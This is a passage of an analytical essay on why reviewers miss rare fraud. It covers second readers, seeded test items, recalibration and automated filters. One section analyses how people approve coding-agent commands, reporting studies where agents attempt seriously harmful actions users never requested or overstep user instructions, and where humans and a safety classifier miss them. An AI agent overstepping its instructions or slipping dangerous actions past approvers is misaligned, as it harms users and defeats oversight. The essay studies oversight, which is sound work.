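The majority rule almost eliminates wrongful refusals, so it might suit a company that gets too many complaints, but it doesn't reduce missed fraud. Letting either reviewer object reduces misses, with fewer wrongful refusals than telling one reviewer to be stricter. A reviewer working alone would have to lower c to about 0.36 to catch as many frauds, and would then refuse about 86 honest customers instead of 42.

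### When two reviewers miss the same request

The 26% figure holds only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. This is doubtful for refunds, because some frauds are harder to spot than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the ten clumsy frauds in the queue and 82% of the ten well-disguised ones, which still averages 51%. Then 4% of the clumsy frauds and 67% of the disguised ones would get past both reviewers, or about 36% overall. If the reviewers always missed the same requests, the figure would stay at 51%.

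Low prevalence contributes to this overlap by raising both reviewers' criteria, so both miss a request that is only slightly odd. The field experiment gives a hint of such overlap. If nine people each missed 35% to 40% of blasts independently, their majority vote would miss 17% to 27%. Groups of nine who answered yes or no, with test items at 20%, missed 28%.

Experiments have produced mixed results on how much a second searcher helps. In 2007, Wolfe and others had two people search the same luggage images and found little benefit. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

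Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, suspected that accidental responses had hidden the benefit of a second reader, so they let people correct their answers. People without medical training searched 1,000 mammograms, 2% of which contained a tumor added by the researchers. Those who searched alone missed about 7% of the tumors after corrections. Pairs who worked in separate rooms, where either person could object, missed none. Pairs who sat together and had to agree on each answer missed 2.5%.

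The tumor in that experiment always looked the same and was easy to recognize. A second experiment used several kinds of growth, some of them harmless. Individuals missed 17% of the cancers, and pairs in separate rooms missed about 6%. Pairs would have missed about 3% if their misses had been independent. Individuals also raised false alarms on about 7% of the clear mammograms, and a pair would raise them on about 13% if those errors were independent.

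Pairs who worked apart found more tumors because their combined criterion was lower, whereas pairs who shared a room became better at telling tumors from healthy tissue, though this gain in sensitivity was only just statistically reliable. Kunar and colleagues suggest that one person may have pointed to a suspicious area for both to examine, or that having a partner in the room made people try harder. Either could also happen when refund approvers discuss a case.

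Another way to study overlapping misses is to show one person the same display twice. If misses are random, the chance of missing a target both times is the square of the chance of missing it once. Wolfe's *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes such an experiment, in which 22 people searched for Ts among Ls. As the title indicates, repeated misses depended more on the target than on the surrounding display. Wolfe (2024) reports that misses were mostly random even after the researchers made the two letters more alike, and suggests that a second reader could therefore reduce errors. *Errors in visual search* also found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random, but that people missed more of the faint ones repeatedly.

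A second refund approver would therefore probably help most with frauds that anyone might have noticed, such as a claim that the customer contradicts in the chat. If a lie is convincing, both approvers are likely to believe it.

### Recalibrating what a group believes

A yes-or-no vote doesn't show how confident a person is. Someone who thinks there is a 45% chance that a cell is cancerous votes "no", and so does someone who thinks the chance is 2%. In the field experiment, with test items at 20%, averaging nine people's probabilities produced far fewer misses than counting nine votes.

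Probabilities can still be systematically too low or too high. Epping and colleagues corrected them with a formula that works on log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. If p is the stated probability and f(p) the corrected one, then

ln(f(p) ÷ (1 − f(p))) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

A positive β raises all the probabilities. An α above 1 pushes them away from 50%. With an α of 2 and a β of 2.25, for example, a stated 36% becomes 75%, while a stated 10% stays at about 10%. The researchers estimated α and β from the test items, whose correct labels they knew, and then applied the formula to the rest of the images. They did this first for each person and then for the averages of nine people.

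The results for participants whose test items were 20% blasts were as follows:

| How the answer was reached | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine people, majority of yes or no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, average of recalibrated answers | About 55% | Under 3% |
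| Nine people, average recalibrated again | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting each person's probabilities led to many more misses. A likely reason is that the correct probability for a doubtful cell is often below 50% when only a fifth of cells are blasts. The researchers counted everything below 50% as "no", so more accurate probabilities could lead to more misses. Epping and colleagues also warn that corrections for individuals are unstable when each person has seen few test items. Someone who judged the minimum of 200 images would have received feedback on only about 13 blasts.

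The averages were also too low because averaging does not add up different people's reasons for suspecting a cell. When several people each have some reason, together they may have stronger grounds than any one of them. Roughly three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second correction moved many of these images above 50%, which reduced misses to about 9% with few extra false alarms.

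At the same error rates, a company with the imagined queue would catch 18 of its 20 bad requests and refuse about 29 honest customers, but it would need 9,000 judgments a day. The correction also worked under favorable conditions, because the researchers had randomly divided one collection of photographs into test items and real work. Fraudsters change their stories, so a correction based on last year's frauds might not fit this year's.

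Image-recognition models trained on the yes-or-no majority labels from the 20% condition missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. Models trained on labels from people with balanced test items missed fewer blasts but raised slightly more false alarms. Training a fraud filter on approvers' past decisions could pass their misses on to the filter in the same way.

### Bursts, fictional threats and catch trials

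Researchers and airports have seeded test items in several other ways. In the 2007 experiments, Wolfe and others showed people 1,000 luggage images, 2% of them with weapons, and interrupted the work with ten bursts of 40 images. Half the images in each burst had weapons, and people got feedback on their answers. With the bursts, people missed no larger a share of weapons when weapons were rare than when they were common. But they also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity stayed about the same, and the bursts added 40% to the work.

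It is uncertain how long a burst helps. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the benefit at a few dozen images, but in Wolfe's melanoma study the effect of earlier feedback hardly faded over 80 pictures.

Becker and colleagues tested whether test items work better in a burst or spread out. In an experiment with 102 students searching for a rare T, they added 50 items with feedback, either all together in the middle of the session or scattered through it. Both methods helped people find more of the real targets, and the researchers could not detect a difference in benefit. An employer who also wants to track performance over a shift could therefore scatter the test items.

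Another experiment by the same team separated the effects of feedback and frequency. Eighty-one people searched for two letters, one appearing in 80% of the test items and the other in 20%. People who got no feedback on the test items improved only at detecting the more common letter, while those who got feedback improved at detecting both. This supports the team's view that test items work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback helps by ensuring that people notice the targets they missed. It is also some evidence that the balanced items on DiagnosUs would have had an effect even without the prizes.

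Test items have to resemble what people should be looking for. In the 2007 experiments, people found more of the rare tools when another tool appeared often. But adding a water bottle as a second target in 44% of the luggage images did not improve detection of a gun that appeared in 1%.

Airports in many countries use a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a fictional gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than those without it, and screeners found their work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, though, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily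 check how much the fictional threats improve detection.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe studied whether test items could replace a second reader. In the usual Australian procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe imitated this with volunteers searching for a T in visual noise. In the alternative, only one person searched each image, and the time saved went on "catch trials", additional images that always contained a target. These raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The volunteers knew about the catch trials in advance and received feedback on them.

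The catch trials probably led people to find more targets than double reading did, but also to raise more false alarms. The evidence for better sensitivity was weak. In a second experiment, with blurred disks that looked more like tumors, false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and there was no sign of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

Only seven pairs of searchers took part in each experiment, so the estimates are imprecise. Some of the additional false alarms with catch trials may have come from the review rule, which let either of two reviewers confirm a suspected target, whereas under double reading a single reviewer decided disputed cases. However, the comparison favoured catch trials by matching the number of images rather than the time spent. In the first experiment, people took 23 seconds to clear an image with catch trials and 14 without them.

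### What a refund company could copy

A refund company could make fake bad requests by changing the names and order details in old frauds. Raising prevalence from 2% to 10% in a queue of 1,000 would take 89 fakes and add about 9% more work. Reaching 50% would take 960 and nearly double the work. The payment system would also have to recognize the fakes, so that approving one doesn't send money to anyone.

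The fakes would need to cover every kind of fraud that matters, including rare ones such as a refund to a stranger's gift card. The collection would also need new fakes regularly, or approvers would learn to recognize the old ones.

Some test items should be good requests, as on DiagnosUs. Approvers who receive feedback only on bad requests would learn of their misses but not their false alarms, and de Haan's luggage searchers became quicker to object under those conditions. Even with a good mix, the biggest drawback of test items is probably that approvers wrongly refuse more requests, which a company could overlook if it counted only the fakes they caught. The company doesn't need to deceive approvers about the tests, because Chen and Howe's volunteers changed their criterion even though they knew there would be catch trials.

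Epping and colleagues recommend one set of test items for training, with as many positives as the employer likes, and another for measurement, with the same prevalence as the real work. For refunds, the measurement set would have to be large. At 2% prevalence, 1,000 test requests would contain only 20 bad ones, and an approver who missed half of them might have a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. Pooling the results of many approvers would require fewer test requests per person and would still show whether the team as a whole misses too many bad requests.

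A confidence score takes less work, because the approver has already read the file and only has to move a slider. But people need a reason to answer honestly. DiagnosUs used a quadratic scoring rule, which penalizes an answer by the square of its distance from the truth. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance of fraud gets the best expected score by answering 20%. A refund company could score approvers this way only on requests where it knows the truth, which again means test items or investigated cases.

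With one approver per request, the company would have no group average to recalibrate. It could still avoid the problem that individual recalibration caused on DiagnosUs by dropping the 50% cut-off. If a company wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low, it should hold a request when the probability of fraud exceeds

cost of a wrongful refusal ÷ (cost of a wrongful refusal + cost of a paid fraud)

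If paying a fraudulent request costs the company four times as much as wrongly refusing a legitimate one, it should hold every request scored above a 20% chance of fraud. This rule works only if the scores are roughly accurate, and it would fail if an approver scored nearly every request at 1%.

A second reader is the most expensive of the three, since reading every request twice doubles the labor. Kunar and colleagues mention a Spanish study that found double reading of mammograms was not cost-effective. A company could reserve the second reader for large refunds, where each fraud caught saves more money. Sending the second reader only the requests that the first wanted to refuse would be a mistake. It would protect honest customers, but every fraud the first reader approved would still go through.

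The second reviewer should also work without seeing the first one's decision, and might start from a different part of the file. If one reviewer starts with the agent's summary and the other with the delivery record, they may be less likely to miss the same frauds. Nobody seems to have tested this with refunds, but a company could do so cheaply by giving both reviewers the same fake requests and counting how often both approve them.

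## Dangerous commands in a coding agent's approval prompts

The most direct evidence on how people approve an AI agent's actions comes from programming. A coding agent writes and tests software by running commands on the user's computer, and a wrong command can delete files or send private data to a stranger. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has usually asked users to approve such commands one at a time. These prompts form an approval queue whose targets are dangerous commands.

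Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic compared the testers with its classifier, an automated approver that blocks commands it classifies as too risky.

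The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they came early in a session, but only about 5% when they came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout a session.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

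| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but 5% of those it missed, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to spot too. If either could have stopped a command, the testers and the classifier together would have caught 943, six more than the classifier alone.

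A proper comparison also needs false-alarm rates, which Anthropic does not report for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives figures for an earlier version of the classifier on other data. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones that the agent had attempted in real work. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The two rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.6 and a c of about 0.85. The classifier is therefore also biased toward allowing actions, but it still catches most dangerous ones because it distinguishes them so well from ordinary ones.

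The classifier's only job was to look for danger, while the testers were writing software and hadn't been told to look for anything. The experiment therefore shows how busy users respond to prompts, but it is weak evidence of how well a careful reviewer would do. The March article concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

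Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved commands by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. But users chose their own settings, and people working on riskier systems may prefer to approve commands themselves.

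### Why users reject more plans than commands

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to the August article, and 93% according to the March article. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably harmless but suspects that many users approve them by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether they do, because even a perfect approver would approve 98% of requests in the imagined refund queue.

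Approval rates also leave out other kinds of supervision, such as interrupting the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis in which experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, so they don't approve everything it puts in front of them. But many rejections may be requests for changes rather than signs that the user spotted a danger. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study that observed 19 developers, describes planning as a loop in which the developer and the agent revise the plan until the developer is satisfied.

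Developers also have good reasons to read plans closely. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) put effort into plans because fixing a design is easier than fixing the finished code. They rarely watched the agent's individual steps. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of the 21 experienced users surveyed preferred to check in at key milestones. Users see plans less often than commands, and the plan determines whether they get the software they want.

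If users want to change four plans in ten, they often have reason to object to a plan but probably very rarely have reason to object to a command. The low-prevalence effect would predict the difference in rejection rates, but the difference would also arise if users cared more about plans.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't make a command's effect clear contributed to 31. Refund staff presumably can't turn off their queue, but a button that approves a whole page of requests would similarly let them skip reviewing each one.

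### Is this the low-prevalence effect?

Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of otherwise harmless ones, and most of them approved it. This looks like the low-prevalence effect, but the study can't establish that because it had no comparison group for whom dangerous commands were common. Some of the 910 testers who approved the command might have done so however common such commands were.

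The fall from 17% to 5% is also inconclusive, because several things change together during a session. The tester sees more evidence that danger is rare, gets more tired, presses "approve" more times in a row and becomes more absorbed in the programming.

Rarity alone could produce such a fall. Suppose that a tester starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are. After n harmless commands in a row, a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 in n + 2. The odds that it is harmless are then n + 1 to 1, and the formula for the best criterion becomes

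c = ln(n + 1) ÷ d′

With a d′ of 2, this tester would catch 42% of dangerous commands after 10 prompts and 17% after 50, even without getting tired or forming a habit. The real testers caught far fewer at both stages, so the model doesn't fit their results closely. But the model does show that a decline during a session is not in itself a sign of fatigue. The vigilance decrement is also a somewhat doubtful explanation because a prompt, like a mammogram, stays on the screen until someone responds.

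The decline may even reflect differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't mention randomizing session length or the position of the dangerous command. Only testers who got through at least 50 prompts could see the command that late, and people who approve without reading get through prompts fastest. Careless testers may therefore make up a larger share of the late cases, which would lower the refusal rate even if nobody's behavior changed. Choosing a random position within each session would not fix this, since short sessions have no late prompts.

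Records of real code reviews give some evidence that people approve more of AI agents' work out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of software changes that AI agents had submitted. Reviewers approved 30% in the first half of their reviews and 37% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Approvals of human programmers' changes in the same projects did not rise over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The researchers favor habit as the explanation but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable.

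*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that reviewers' comments stayed as specific and as varied as before. This slightly weakens the case for habit, although a reviewer who approves without reading leaves no comment to analyze.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user has to supervise it while pursuing their own goal. Anthropic's testers were in this position, much like office workers who meet a phishing email while doing something else. Without a group that only approved commands, we can't tell how much having both tasks mattered.

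### When bad actions are common

In three other studies, bad actions were common and judging them was the participants' main task. People still approved many of them.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* gives results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands are threats, and the game warns players about them. Over 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats. They also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of those that cleared out old build files.

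Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the clearly dangerous ones they saw. Rarity may explain part of the gap, but the players had also been warned, had no other work to do, and saw different commands. They missed more towards the end of a game, even though threats stayed common, perhaps because time was running out.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or reject every action let through 40% of these bad actions. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions, which left ten prompts and raised the prevalence of bad actions from 39% to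 70%. This group let through 46% of the bad actions, so the higher prevalence didn't visibly help.

However, Yan defined bad actions strictly. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and more than four in five people in both groups approved it. Many of them may have been happy for the assistant to make the call.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people miss bad actions because the prompt doesn't tell them enough. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, and the prompt doesn't reveal that the file contains the full invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, with one of four displays:

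| What the display showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Between the first display and the last, users became better at recognizing malicious requests (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and readier to object (c fell from about 0.8 to 0.2). Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from spelling out the effect could be due to chance, because only 20 users saw each display.

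With the short description, people approved more than half of the malicious requests, even though half of all requests were malicious. A prompt that leaves out the important fact can therefore cause a high miss rate even when malicious requests are common.

Recent experience with an agent may also affect how well people catch its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made a hidden mistake and sometimes failed a visible check. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The 11 cases came from six people, and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one, so this is only weak evidence that a reminder of the agent's fallibility wears off quickly.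 People also judged their own checking poorly, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they left a hidden mistake in place.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find out why people approve dangerous commands, an experimenter could show every tester the same number of prompts and the same dangerous command near the end, and assign these differences at random:

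| What differs between testers | What it would test |
|---|---|
| One earlier command in 100 is dangerous, or one in five | Rarity |
| The prompts begin at once, or after an hour of coding without any | Time on task |
| Testers never have to refuse a harmless command, or often have to for a dull reason, such as a wrong folder name | Habit |
| Testers write software as well, or only approve commands | The pull of the main task |

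The dull refusals would interrupt the run of approvals while keeping dangerous commands rare. If testers then caught more dangerous commands, habit would be a likely cause of the earlier misses, but looking for wrong folder names would also make testers read each prompt, and that could explain the improvement. If they caught no more than before, rarity would become a more plausible cause.

Testers who miss most of the dangerous commands will not notice how common those commands are, so the experimenter should tell them in advance what share of the prompts contain dangerous commands, as Epping and colleagues did in their blood cell experiment. The prompts should also include harmless commands that look alarming, so the experimenter can measure false alarms.

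If 15% of testers normally refuse the command, an experimenter would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been enough for four groups. The same design would work with refund files.

### How a refund proposal differs from a permission prompt

The 86% miss rate is a poor estimate for refund staff, who should be more careful because judging requests is their main task, whereas for the testers it was an interruption. The testers also had nothing to lose, since they worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. Refund staff risk their employer's money, so they have a little more reason to be careful than the testers did, but probably less than a developer whose own files are at risk.

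Refund requests are harder to judge in another respect, because a false claim about a lost parcel can look exactly like a true one. The swapped command was clearly dangerous to anyone who read and understood it.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the study to explain why the classifier was becoming the default, so it had an interest in showing a large gap between people and the classifier. Nobody else seems to have repeated the experiment. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, nevertheless finds it believable that asking people to confirm every few steps does not keep them safe. The direction of the result is easier to trust than its exact size.

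The finding about missing facts probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on the approver being busy with something else. A proposal that reads "refund $80 to the customer's card" looks routine. An approver would have more reason to stop if the proposal also showed that the customer paid with a different card and changed the details during the chat. Hossain and colleagues recommend taking such facts from a trusted record of what happened instead of from the agent's description.

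Anthropic's classifier likewise receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful. In the March tests, it did worse when it also received the agent's messages and command results. Nobody seems to have tested whether refund approvers would catch more fraud if they saw the customer's messages and payment details before the agent's summary.

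## Return-fraud checks after an automated filter

Retailers already have people check refunds after software has chosen which ones they see. Happy Returns, a UPS subsidiary, collects customers' returns to online shops. It looks mainly for "decoy returns", in which a customer buys an expensive item and hands back a cheaper lookalike. CBS News' *How retailers are using AI to stop return fraud* describes a customer who returned a $36.99 sweater in place of a $200 one. The two differed slightly in color and knit.

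The Denver Gazette's *UPS company deploys AI to spot fakes amid surge in holiday returns*, a Reuters story from December 2025, describes the checks:

1. The customer requests a return online, and software looks for warning signs, such as a request made before the item has arrived or several email addresses linked to one shopper.
2. The customer takes the item to a counter in one of nearly 8,000 shops. A worker there can compare it with a photo and reject an obvious mismatch.
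3. At a warehouse, auditors open the packages that the software flagged and photograph the contents.
4. An AI tool compares these photographs with images of the right item. People review its assessment and decide whether to withhold the refund.

The software flagged less than 1% of returns, and people confirmed about 10% of those as fraud. Later reports put the confirmed share higher, at roughly 13.5% (CBS News) and at 18% since the tool's launch in November 2025 (Retail TouchPoints, *How Everlane Plugged Fraudulent Returns Leaks, Saving more than $30K Per Month*, 2026).

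The increase may not be real, because the article with the 18% figure is about a single clothing retailer, Everlane, and doesn't make clear whether the figure covers other shops. If it is real, the software may have become better at choosing packages. Happy Returns feeds confirmed frauds back into the software, which then flags the same customers' email and home addresses. The inspectors may also have become better at spotting fraud, or more willing to call a return fraudulent.

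### Two very different percentages

Happy Returns and the National Retail Federation, the main American retail association, also estimate that 9% of all returns are fraudulent. The 10% that inspectors confirmed is a share of flagged returns only, so the two figures are not comparable. Confirmed frauds make up less than 0.1% of all returns, or less than 0.2% using the later figure of 18%.

The 9% figure comes from National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), which describes a survey of 358 people who work in e-commerce at large American retailers, conducted in August and September 2025. Respondents estimated what percentage of their returns were fraudulent, and 9% is the average answer among companies that track such incidents. Nobody inspected a sample of packages to check the estimates.

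The survey also covers more kinds of fraud, such as empty boxes, false tracking labels and customers who overstate how many items they sent back, whereas Happy Returns' image tool only detects wrong items. "Wardrobing", which means wearing clothes and then returning them, can't explain the gap because the survey question excluded it and the tool doesn't detect it.

The 9% figure can't be right for the packages that reach Happy Returns' warehouses unless the screening works badly. At that rate, auditors who opened packages at random and recognized every fraud would find it in 9% of them, almost as often as they confirmed it in flagged packages. Fraud is probably much rarer in the packages that reach the warehouses than in returns generally. Happy Returns told WSB-TV (*Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay*, 2026) that it catches most fraud at the drop-off counters, and having to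 appear in person probably deters some fraudsters. Everlane's logistics director spoke of "the 99% of returners who aren't involved in return fraud", although he may not have meant it as a measurement.

Happy Returns sells fraud screening, so it benefits if retailers believe fraud is common. In WSOC-TV's *Warehouse uses AI to fight fraudulent returns* (2026), a November report, the company's chief operating officer still said that fraud affects about one return in ten.

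### Frauds that the inspectors don't count

Even the 10% is not the true share of fraud among the flagged packages, because it depends on how well the inspectors work. If p is the true share, h the inspectors' hit rate and f their false-alarm rate, then

confirmed share = p × h + (1 − p) × f

If 20% of flagged packages are fraudulent and inspectors never accuse an honest customer, then inspectors who recognize half of the frauds will confirm fraud in 10% of the packages, and inspectors who recognize nine in ten will confirm it in 18%. Both published figures could therefore describe the same mix of packages. False alarms would raise the confirmed share. A share of 10% could also include 8% of packages that were fraudulent and 2% that came from honest customers who lost their refunds.

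The inspectors' judgments also depend on the software. A product manager at Happy Returns told WSOC-TV that the AI first flags an item as a suspected mismatch, and she then checks whether it is right. If the AI doesn't flag a clever copy, the inspector may be less likely to notice the mismatch.

The count doesn't include fraud in unflagged packages. Supply Chain Dive reports that Happy Returns, in its announcement, described nearly all returns from its counters as verified legitimate. But most of those returns were physically checked only at the counter, and the company's chief executive says it is hard for "a busy human" to notice different stitching on a dress.

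Even if fraud is rare among unflagged returns, the software could easily miss more frauds than the inspectors find. Of a million returns, the software might flag 10,000 and the inspectors confirm 1,000 as fraudulent. If 0.5% of the other 990,000 were fraudulent, the software would have missed almost 5,000 frauds. The company could estimate how many it misses by having auditors open a random sample of unflagged packages, but it doesn't seem to have published such a check.

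### How a filter splits the queue

A refund company could use a similar filter on its agent's proposals. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 requests are bad, and the filter flags 80% of the bad requests and 4% of the good ones. An approver then reviews the flagged requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 160 | 40 |
| Good requests | 392 | 9,408 |
| Total | 552 | 9,448 |
| Prevalence of bad requests | 29% | 0.4% |

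The filter raises prevalence from 2% to 29% in one group and lowers it to 0.4% in the other. A short formula gives the result for any filter:

odds that a flagged request is bad = odds before filtering × (share of bad requests flagged ÷ share of good requests flagged)

Before filtering, the odds that a request is bad are 200 to 9,800, or about 0.02. The filter is 20 times as likely to flag a bad request as a good one, so the odds that a flagged request is bad are about 0.41, a probability of 29%.

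The low-prevalence effect is mainly a risk in the unflagged group, if anyone reviews it. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best criterion c is about 0.45 in the flagged group and 2.7 in the unflagged group. The reviewer would then catch about 71% of the bad requests in the flagged group but only about 4% in the unflagged group. Sawyer and Hancock described this "prevalence paradox" for email. If the company pays unflagged requests automatically, all 40 bad ones get through because of the filter rather than anyone's low expectations.

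At Happy Returns, the counter workers should be the most exposed to the effect, because they see every return and nearly all returns are probably honest. They may also have other shop work to do. The warehouse inspectors see a much higher share of fraud, but the effect may still affect them. In the 2005 baggage experiment, people missed more targets at 10% prevalence than at 50%.

A filter can also make the flagged requests harder to judge. It removes most of the ordinary honest requests, so the honest ones that remain tend to look odd. An approver who relies on the same warning signs as the filter will struggle to tell them from frauds. Happy Returns partly avoids this problem because its inspectors open the package, which gives them evidence the software didn't have when it flagged the return. A refund approver might also need new evidence, such as information from the courier.

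### When people misjudge the common cases

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to people who work behind such a filter. They looked at "learning to defer", a method in which an AI model decides some cases itself and passes the difficult ones to a person.

The researchers first tested which cases three versions of this method pass on. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the models deferred roughly a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of that class. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, the rarer class would make up between 12% and 16% of the cases the person sees, up from 3%. The shift could be much larger with photographs of galaxies. After the researchers made one type of galaxy scarce in the training data, that type made up about 90% of the cases that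 two of the three versions deferred.

The researchers then tested whether such a lopsided set affects human judgment. They analyzed the answers of 226 people recruited online, who each classified 150 deferred photographs of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth". Smooth galaxies made up 50% of the photographs for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. Everyone first saw six examples of each type, and the 15 people with the best results won a £5 bonus. Nobody received feedback during the task.

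People made more mistakes on the common type of galaxy, whereas the low-prevalence effect would have led them to miss more of the rare type. They classified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when most galaxies were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when few were, although the difference between 72% and 79% could be due to chance. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies followed the same pattern.

The group that saw mostly smooth galaxies mislabeled 38% of them as the rare type, compared with 28% in the balanced group. If fraud were the rare type, the same pattern would mean that reviewers catch at least as much of it as before but wrongly refuse more honest customers.

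Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected equal numbers of each galaxy type. The six examples of each type may have encouraged this. Psychologists describe a similar test-taker's effect, in which students taking a multiple-choice test may doubt themselves when the correct answer seems to be "A" many times in a row, and may change an answer to break the run.

The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. Pesenti and colleagues found that in the lopsided sets, people were more often wrong when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones. But this could happen even if people didn't doubt the run. Long runs in a lopsided set usually consist of the common answer, so the answer that ends them is usually the rare one. In the group with mostly smooth galaxies, only about one in five "non-smooth" answers was right. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and inconclusive.

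The main result is stronger because the researchers assigned people to the sets at random and drew the galaxies from the same collection. It counts against applying visual-search findings directly to refunds, because the task resembles the work of an approver behind a filter. People judged one whole case at a time, did not have to hunt for a small object, and never learned whether they were right. A company that assumes its approvers are too lenient because fraud is rare could make matters worse by urging them to be stricter.

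The result also fits the earlier experiments in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared without feedback. It is probably not the concept change that Levari and colleagues found, because the mix of galaxies stayed the same throughout. Accuracy also didn't change reliably during the 150 trials, so people didn't seem to adjust to the set.

The galaxy experiment differs from refund work in some ways. Its rarest type still made up 10% of the images, and mistakes had no consequences except perhaps a lost bonus. Approvers usually know that most customers are honest, so they are unlikely to expect half of all requests to be bad, but they may well expect this of requests the software has flagged. If Happy Returns' inspectors expected this, they would probably refuse too many honest customers, because they confirm fraud in only 10% to 18% of flagged returns.

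Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. For refunds, an employer could tell approvers roughly what share of flagged requests has turned out to be bad. This should help approvers who expect too much fraud, but it might raise the criterion of those who already let too much through. The employer could use test items to find out which problem a team has.

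### Damage photographs made with AI

Approvers can also miss fraud because the evidence looks genuine. Lu reported that Chinese shoppers had used AI to add mold to photos of fruit they received. One seller of electric toothbrushes received a picture of a rusty toothbrush.

American retailers have received such pictures too. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Damage Claims Trigger Retail Crackdown on Return Fraud* describes how Scott Tannen, who runs the bedding company Boll & Branch, noticed that a tear in a photographed sheet did not look like frayed cotton. One of the customer's pictures carried an AI watermark. Tannen then checked other recent claims and found several more photographs that seemed AI-generated.

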